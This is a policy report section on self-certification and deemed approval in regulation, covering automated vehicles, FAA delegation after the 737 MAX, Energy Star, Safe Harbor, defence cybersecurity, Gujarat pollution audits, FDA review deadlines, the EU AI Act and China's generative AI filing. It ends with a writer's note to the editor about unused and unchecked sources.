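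The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill introduced in February, would forbid companies to sell an automated driving system without a safety case, a document that supports the maker's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, the methods the maker used to look for hazards, and how the system handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write these requirements into a safety standard.

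Under the bill as introduced, the company would have to show NHTSA its safety case only on request. There would be no waiting period, so the agency's silence would not count as approval. In January Smart Cities Dive described an earlier draft under which companies would have submitted every safety case to NHTSA, though they could still have certified it themselves. Few companies make automated driving systems, so NHTSA could ask all of them for their safety cases under the introduced bill, but it would not be required to.

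The second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard. Makers would then certify to the department that their systems meet the standard, with a safety case showing that the automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Operators would have to report serious crashes. The bill would leave existing liability rules unchanged, so injured people could still sue.

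Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) gives the argument for this approach. Marc Scribner, an analyst at the foundation that publishes the magazine, says that people do not yet agree on what performance standard driverless vehicles should meet or how to test it. A fixed test could also reward companies for preparing their software for that test alone. But without an agreed test, NHTSA would struggle to show that a safety case is wrong, because checking a long argument about software takes specialists and access to the company's data. A stopping distance, by comparison, can be measured in an afternoon.

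The truck bill's comparison with human drivers would take a lot of driving to check. Suppose trucks with human drivers have 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. An automated fleet with the same rate would average three fatal crashes in 200 million miles, and would have about a 5% chance of having none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). So a company would need about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its trucks are no worse than human drivers. No company could do this before its first sale. A safety case would therefore have to rely on simulations, less serious crashes and the company's reasoning, all of which are easier to dispute.

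Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. A House committee passed the truck bill in May with only two votes against. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that campaigners want the new Democratic majority to abandon it, partly because they think it would speed the rollout of untested vehicles. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, said that members would not start from scratch. The SELF DRIVE Act had made less progress. The committee responsible for car safety passed a separate vehicle bill without major provisions on automated driving, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). (Despite that title, only a committee had passed the truck bill.)

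NHTSA may act without a new law. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. If these are as objective as the brake standard, carmakers could self-certify their driving software and NHTSA could test whether it complies. The Transportation Department is also loosening some older standards. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars.

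### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design, and each finished plane then needs its own certificate that it matches the design and is safe to fly. This is affirmative approval, but the FAA does not do most of the checking itself. US law lets it delegate the work, and under a programme created in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of employees whom it pays to make findings on the FAA's behalf.

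The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers' engineers because they know the aircraft best and the agency could not hire enough people to replace them. The FAA is supposed to decide the riskiest questions itself. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail if the agency doesn't know which questions are risky.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

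The FAA's experts did not fully understand this change. Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it believed the software would hardly ever operate in normal flight. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

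Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA had the power to ground the plane, but it instead ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a malfunction while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

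Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve the individual employees who make findings on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can be penalized. Because the MCAS assessment relied on mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, the agency also can't delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about pilot reactions.

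These reforms left the employees on the manufacturer's payroll. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced the scope for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA can also miss faults when it certifies planes itself. In late 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates for individual MAX planes. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing's workers had removed the panel in the factory and put it back without four bolts, and nobody had recorded the work. The FAA had been responsible for issuing that plane's certificate, but an inspector who checks a finished plane and its paperwork is unlikely to find missing bolts behind a wall if there is no record that anyone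 removed them.

The FAA has since returned some of this work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegation programme for three years. From 29 September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX planes and some 787s, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. This did not loosen the 2020 limits on delegating design findings, which address what went wrong with MCAS. The FAA said the change would give its inspectors more time to watch planes being built. If they use the time that way, the change could be worthwhile, because someone on the factory floor is more likely to notice an unrecorded repair than someone signing the final certificate.

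## How accurate are certifications that nobody checks, and what do deadlines do to review?

The 737 MAX crashes exposed serious errors in one manufacturer's findings, but a single disaster is weak evidence of how often certifications are false. Measuring that requires checking certifications that would normally go unchecked, and few people have tried. The best evidence comes from household appliances, privacy policies, military suppliers and factory pollution. Research on how deadlines affect an agency's own review mainly concerns medicines and is more disputed.

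### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than ordinary models. Until 2010 most manufacturers certified their own products. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, then submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two, and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

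One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials, who ran the label with the Department of Energy, thought that probably nobody had read the product description. An automated system handled such filings and alerted staff only if the data looked unusual, and the clock's energy figures were plausible. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It queried a claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar product on its list, but accepted an email from the fake company confirming the figure.

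Four of the products needed independent verification. Staff rejected a fan after finding that the designated testing organisation had never tested it, and a similar check kept a light bulb from being approved. An air cleaner was approved after the investigators left the space for its safety-test file number blank and then confirmed by email that it met the standard. The photograph of it on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The investigators never received an answer about the fourth product, a string of lights.

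The 15 out of 20 roughly measures how often the certification process missed a lie. It doesn't estimate how many real Energy Star products fell short, because the investigators lied every time and most manufacturers presumably don't. GAO did not evaluate the checks made after certification, when the agencies tested some popular products and companies tested their competitors'. Those checks sometimes worked. The Department of Energy had recently ordered LG to take the label off some refrigerators after a dispute over how the company measured their energy use.

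Officials also hoped the threat of prosecution would deter false claims, but the warning on the forms cited the wrong part of the US Code, and some forms had no warning.

Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme overhauled its standards and certification after the embarrassing report. In April 2010 the EPA stopped approving products automatically and began asking for laboratory reports. Since 2011, each product has had to be tested by a recognised laboratory and approved by an independent certification body before it can carry the label. The certification bodies also retest a sample of certified models every year.

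### Safe Harbor

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. From 2000, US companies could still receive such data by certifying to the Department of Commerce that they followed the seven principles of a scheme called Safe Harbor. *The US Safe Harbor*, a 2008 study by the Australian consultancy Galexia, checked whether they did.

The official list had 1,597 entries. Galexia tested each against only one of the seven principles, which required companies to offer people a way to pursue complaints, and 348 organisations (22% of the list) passed. Some entries were duplicates or had lapsed, and just under a third of the roughly 1,100 current members passed. Full compliance was probably lower, since any company that followed all seven principles would have to pass this test.

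Twenty companies displayed a Department of Commerce seal without complying with the scheme, and some of them had made the seal themselves with graphics software. Another 24 claimed that the department or the EU had certified them, although the companies had only certified themselves.

These problems should not have surprised the authorities. World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* describes a 2001 study that found low compliance among the scheme's first members, and a European Commission paper that confirmed the study's findings in 2002. The requirement was easy to check, since Galexia could do much of the work by reading companies' websites, but the department accepted certifications without checking them.

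Enforcement began after Galexia's report, when the Federal Trade Commission took action against six organisations that had falsely claimed to be members, as Galexia (2010) noted, and later against Google, Facebook and MySpace. The six settled without paying fines and promised not to misrepresent their membership again, so a company that lied could expect, at worst, an order to stop. Galexia (2013) told the European Parliament that compliance had improved somewhat but that false claims remained common. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement in 2015, mainly because of US government surveillance. Its two successors have also relied on self-certification.

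### Defence contractors

The US defence department is moving some suppliers from self-certification to outside assessment. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements, and for years the department mostly relied on their own assurances that they did. In 2019 its inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some lacked strong passwords or multifactor authentication. The inspector general had not picked the group at random, so the audit cannot show how common these failures were.

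A case that the Justice Department settled in 2025 shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. The defence department's scale for scoring contractors runs from −203 to 110. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142, but it did not correct its report until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. The company paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started.

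The department announced its new programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, in 2019. It simplified the plan in 2021 after small businesses complained about the cost, and began adding the requirements to contracts on 10 November 2025. For the first year, most contractors could still assess themselves. Under the timetable, from 10 November 2026, contracts involving the more sensitive information would generally require an outside assessment every three years. Contractors with only basic contract information can keep assessing themselves.

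The department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment, but only a few hundred had passed one by late 2025. Unless assessors can work much faster, the department will have to delay contracts or grant exceptions. Even after a company passes, a senior official must affirm every year that it still complies, so the department will keep relying on self-certification between assessments. It is too early to tell whether the programme has made contractors' networks more secure.

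Contractors also choose and pay their assessors. The assessors must be accredited and cannot assess a company they have advised, but they still depend on contractors for business. An experiment in India shows how badly this arrangement can fail.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must hire a private firm to audit them each year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, conducted with the regulator.

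Under the normal system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The required measurements would have cost a typical textile plant's auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them all. To check, the researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants in the same places. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the engineers' readings were within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

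For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

These changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better firms.

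Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

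The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would do little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, an auditor known for leniency would attract more work even if somebody occasionally re-measured its readings.

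Gujarat later adopted part of the design. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015. The new rules cited the trial, according to 3ie, which supported the research.

### Why some schemes hold up

Requirements that someone else can measure seem necessary, but they are clearly not enough. The failing schemes mostly had such requirements. A laboratory can measure a dehumidifier's energy use, and anyone can read a privacy policy. But the schemes lacked regular checks like those the regulator makes on American cars.

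Visible failures help only if the people who can see them have a reason to complain. A household with an inefficient refrigerator sees only its total electricity bill. A rival manufacturer has a laboratory and a motive to expose the fault, which is why competitors caught some false Energy Star claims. Anyone with a web browser could see Safe Harbor's failures, but few customers would check whether a company's complaints procedure existed.

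Random checks have the strongest evidence, since they were part of the Gujarat trial. Their main advantage is that a company cannot predict which of its certifications will be checked. They also let the regulator estimate how many certifications are false, which it cannot do by investigating only complaints.

To deter false certification, the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping detection. If a regulator catches one false certification in 20, deterring a company that cares only about money takes a penalty of more than 20 times what it gains by lying. A penalty that large is hard to achieve when the gain is large, as it may be for an AI developer racing to release a product.

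Before the trial in Gujarat, auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports, but this threat had little effect because the regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them. During the trial, the highest and lowest pay differed by only 17,500 rupees per audit. That may have been enough to encourage accurate reports because auditors no longer gained much by pleasing the plants, which could neither choose them nor withhold their fees. Reducing the gain from a false certification may therefore be easier than increasing the penalty.

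These explanations fit the cases, but there are only a handful, and they differ in many other ways. Nobody has run a trial that varies only the size of the penalty or only the frequency of checks.

### How far the findings carry over

These error rates should not be applied to other products. Safe Harbor's low pass rate came from a scheme that had almost no enforcement for eight years, and the 29% in Gujarat refers to readings by auditors the plants had hired. A medical device company that has a valuable reputation and faces a regulator that can order a recall has much more to lose, but it may also have more to gain from an early launch.

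The Energy Star result probably carries over better, because it depends less on the product. If nobody compares a filing with outside evidence, a false filing will look much like a true one, whether it describes a refrigerator or a futures contract. An automated check for missing fields and strange numbers will be better at catching careless applicants than dishonest ones.

The Gujarat design needs a second measurement to compare with the first. Engineers could usually return within about ten days and test the same chimney for the same pollutants. The design would also work for checking a chemical's purity, but not for a safety case, because two honest experts might disagree about whether the case is sound and the regulator would not know which one to pay more.

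None of these schemes was designed to catch a company that sincerely certifies something false because it has misunderstood its own product. Penalties give the company a reason to test more carefully, but they cannot deter a mistake it does not know it is making. Independent testing may find the mistake if the testers look for the right problem.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A regulator that reviews every application can still make mistakes if it has to hurry. Since 1992 US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has agreed to meet deadlines on at least nine in ten applications. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and ten months for others, down from an original 12. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved, but the agency risks losing money that pays its staff.

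Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market and new black-box warnings, the strongest kind on a US drug label. FDA officials challenged the data. Carpenter admitted mistakes and published revised figures, but stood by the conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that, in the revised figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

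These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If three of the 13 actually belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more drugs and more years in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, and showed that deadlines affect when the FDA approves drugs. Before 1992, there was no surge of approvals around the sixth month. Afterwards, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. For other drugs, a surge appeared around month 12, then moved to month ten when the deadline did. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the deadlines.

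The evidence on safety is weaker. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high if approval came in the two months before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Rushed reviews might not be the cause, since drugs that are harder to assess might both take longer to review and be more dangerous. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues compared the drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs that had taken about as long to review before deadlines existed, and got similar results.

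In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained clear data errors. When they corrected the data and added the missing factors, the link with safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli and Lanthier had also written the FDA officials' earlier criticism, so they were defending their own agency's record, but this doesn't make their corrections wrong. Neither side's result is secure, because there were so few withdrawals to study.

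Evidence on deadlines that no law imposes gives some support to Carpenter's view. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 18.64% of them, more than twice the average for other months, and approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. In the United States and the EU, drugs approved during these surges had more reports of harmful effects, even after the researchers accounted for the disease and other characteristics of the drug. Drugs approved in December did not seem more novel or complex than the rest.

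Reports of harmful effects are an imperfect measure because a widely used drug generates more of them. Cohen and colleagues also note that faster approval could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious. The researchers could count reported harms but not the patients the drugs helped.

None of these studies tested deemed approval, under which staff might reject applications they didn't have time to finish reviewing. The 2012 study could not show whether the FDA's deadlines led to more rejections, because it included only drugs the agency eventually approved.

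## Which AI rules in force rely on self-certification or silence?

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on self-certification and treats silence as approval in only a few narrow cases. China also makes companies assess their own generative AI services, but a new public chatbot there needs a positive answer from the regulator.

The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed those requirements, so no company has to certify a high-risk system under them yet. The Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply.

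### How a company certifies its own system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act's Annex III. The company must first meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security.

The company then assesses itself through a procedure called internal control. Under Annex VI, it checks that its quality management system complies with the Act and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that this procedure involves no "notified body", the EU's term for an outside assessor that a government has designated.

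If the company is satisfied that the system meets the requirements, it signs a declaration saying so and takes legal responsibility for that claim. It adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe, and registers itself and the system in an EU database. It can then start selling, with no waiting period and no deadline by which the authorities must respond.

A US futures exchange has to send its certification to the CFTC, whereas the European company keeps its declaration in its own files for ten years and gives the authorities a copy if they ask. An authority could pick a random sample of systems to check from the database, but it would have to request the documents for each one.

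The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in its first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA similarly lets companies plan updates to medical software in advance, but the FDA approves those plans, whereas under internal control the company approves its own.

Some high-risk systems need an outside assessor.

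| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems that fully follow official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

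A provider that needs a notified body can generally choose which one, and it pays the fees. Auditors in Gujarat worked under the same arrangement before the trial there and reported many polluting plants as clean. The Act provides some protection against this by having national authorities designate and monitor the notified bodies. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum services.

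The Omnibus adds another arrangement for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the European Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider still pays the notified body directly, but if the Commission chooses that body, as the text seems to intend, the body would have less to gain from being lenient.

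The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The Act's fines give companies a reason to certify honestly, but they may not deter a large company that is unlikely to be caught. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most obligations, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion falsely certifies a system, and authorities catch one such company in 20. Even if they always imposed the full 3%, or €300 million, the expected fine would be only €15 million. The company could easily gain more than that by launching early, although it would also risk having to withdraw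 the product.

### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

A company can avoid all of these steps if it concludes that its system isn't high-risk, even though the system falls within one of the Annex III areas. Article 6 allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
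- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that puts CVs into a standard format might meet the first condition. The software that ranks applicants almost certainly couldn't use the exemption, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

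The company makes this judgement itself, without needing anyone's agreement first. It must write down its assessment before it sells the system, register the system in the EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for these systems. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that the political deal of May 2026 restored it. The final law calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but companies no longer have to summarise in their entry why they think the system isn't high-risk. An outsider can therefore see which of the four conditions a company relies on, but not why the company thinks it applies.

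A company's own decision that its system isn't high-risk may turn out to be the most important certification in the Act. A company that wrongly declares a high-risk system compliant still has to write the documentation and go through the checks, while one that wrongly decides its system isn't high-risk skips nearly all of that work. Authorities can reclassify the system later, but only if they notice it, which will be much harder if the company never registers.

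Companies also have little official guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but AI Law Wiki dates the draft to 19 May.

### The new dates

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed those for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the law are that technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise the system.

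The delay can exempt some systems permanently. A system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches its applicant-ranking software in November 2027 might never have to certify that version, while a competitor that launches a month later would. The exemption isn't permanent for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

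### Certifying without a standard

American carmakers can certify their own brakes because the law specifies how quickly a car has to stop. The AI Act's requirements are much less specific. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, but doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate for software that ranks job applicants or scores exams.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. If no standard exists, most companies can still certify themselves, but each has to decide what the law means and defend its reading if an authority disagrees, so two honest companies could certify very different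 levels of safety. The Commission can issue its own specifications if the standards come too late.

If no standard exists for a biometric system and the Commission has not issued specifications to use instead, the provider cannot assess the system itself under internal control and must go to a notified body.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify a system without harmonised standards. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, with questions on six aspects of trustworthy AI. The system came from an art installation that uses a webcam to read viewers' facial expressions and changes a film in response. The original software was no longer under development, so they rebuilt it, then found its faults, improved it and assessed it again.

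They examined only reliability and fairness, two of the six aspects, because they didn't have time to cover others with a similar level of risk.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in choosing among four emotions | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy, a measure of uncertainty | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original's accuracy looked tolerable on paper, since guessing would be right about 25% of the time. But testing showed the model was barely more confident in its answer than in the alternatives. Its entropy was almost at the maximum for four choices, which is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). The earlier assessment, which relied on documents, had missed this.

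The improved version passed, but the results show how much discretion a self-assessor has. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces and 62% for African-American ones, a gap the researchers judged acceptable. For people over 70 it was 45.6%, which they accepted because they couldn't find more training data and older people weren't the installation's main audience. They said other uses would require a fix before certification.

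The higher confidence isn't clearly an improvement either. If the 78.7% is an average over all answers, the model is about ten percentage points more confident than it is accurate, so it would often give wrong answers with high confidence. An outside assessor might have asked about this gap. The accuracy figures also don't isolate the effect of changing the model, because the researchers changed the data too.

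Autischer and colleagues state that passing did not make the system legally compliant. Fraunhofer's catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, and completing it isn't the procedure the Act requires. A company would also need a quality management system, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment. It would have to check that its use of the system was legal, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

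The Act also lists emotion recognition as a biometric use. Once the requirements apply, a company selling this system would need a notified body to assess it if there were no harmonised standards or Commission specifications. The study shows that a structured self-assessment can help developers find faults, but in that case the company couldn't legally rely on one for this product.

### Where silence can count as approval

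Article 60 of the AI Act covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale, such as a company trying its hiring software on real applicants. The article appears to treat the company's testing plan as approved if the national authority hasn't answered within 30 days, but only in countries whose law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere the company needs an actual authorisation, so a plan that could go ahead after a month without an answer in one country could wait indefinitely in another.

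As in US drug trials, informed consent provides some of the protection. Article 61 of the AI Act requires it and lets participants leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must also tell them how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed or disregarded. These rules protect a job applicant who takes part in the test, but not people outside it whom the system might affect.

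The Omnibus extended Article 60 from the Annex III uses to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. It created a separate Article 60a for a second group of products, which includes cars, aircraft and now machinery. EU legislators seem to have been more cautious about this group, whose products can kill bystanders. Countries can choose whether to allow tests under Article 60a, and the company and the authority must agree on the testing plan, so the authority's silence shouldn't be enough.

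Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 60. Four months is too short to judge how often authorities will miss the deadline, or whether tests that start after a missed deadline cause more problems than others.

The Act also uses silence in emergencies. A national authority can let a high-risk system onto its market before the conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's lives. It must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, then inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the law deems the authorisation justified. This is much safer than deemed approval of a company's filing, because one authority has already examined the system and the others only decide whether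 to challenge its judgement.

### General-purpose models

A different set of rules covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers don't need approval before releasing these models, but they must document the training and testing and give the documentation to the authorities on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

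Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, including safety testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Notification can therefore come before training ends. It doesn't start a waiting period, and the developer can release the model without a reply.

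A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risks. The Act lets the Commission reject the argument but sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't say that silence means acceptance. The safer reading is that the extra duties continue to apply while the developer waits, since the model still meets the condition that triggered them.

Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. These documents are probably the closest thing in European law to a safety certification for a frontier model. The AI Office can check the report, but the code lets developers release the model before the office has read it.

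Most of the protection therefore has to come from the Commission's powers after a model is released. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement for new models, and August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission can evaluate a model, demand information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

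These powers are stronger than the CFTC's ability to ask an exchange to suspend a contract, but using them takes time and expertise. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation on how the Commission would evaluate models and choose independent experts to help. The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. For those systems, the office can inspect company premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

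### China's filing system

Under China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing if its service is open to the public and could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't need to file.

The company first assesses itself or hires someone to do it. A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national standard, set out what it had to check. Staff had to examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and find at least 98% acceptable. The company also needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and breach of privacy. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model had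 to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit kept companies from passing with a chatbot that refused everything.

These thresholds are far more specific than anything in the AI Act, and an official with access to the model can repeat the tests. But many of the questions concern political content, so a model could pass and be able to help someone break into a computer network.

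The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials there review the file and test the model before the national office makes the final decision. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were asking companies' models batches of questions, and that the process could take months and several attempts.

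The generative AI rules have no clause that treats a regulator's delay as approval, and a company that hears nothing is expected to keep its service off the public market. A separate filing, under 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, does have a deadline. The regulator has 30 working days to register a complete file or explain why it won't, but those rules don't provide for automatic registration if it misses the deadline.

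China's generative AI filing works in practice as affirmative approval, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, usually means putting something on record and so sounds like the European duty to register. A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed the filing usually only has to register the app with the local office.

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the full filing, and a year later the total had passed 700. The regulator cleared at least about 400 in 2025, or roughly eight a week. This is some evidence that a large agency with provincial offices can examine AI products before release without approving any by default. The official lists include only the services that succeeded, so they don't show how long companies waited or how many gave up.

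---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: the researcher's tool barred the page for Article 60 and said not to look for it elsewhere, so I did not use the Article 60 text in the Osborne Clarke document, apart from the clause on national law that you quoted to me. The 30-day rule itself rests on your brief, and I have not checked the article's other conditions. Please decide whether the quoted clause may be used. No page covered China, so that part comes from background knowledge, and its figures need checking and updating for 2026.*

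## What have US lawmakers and the White House proposed for AI?

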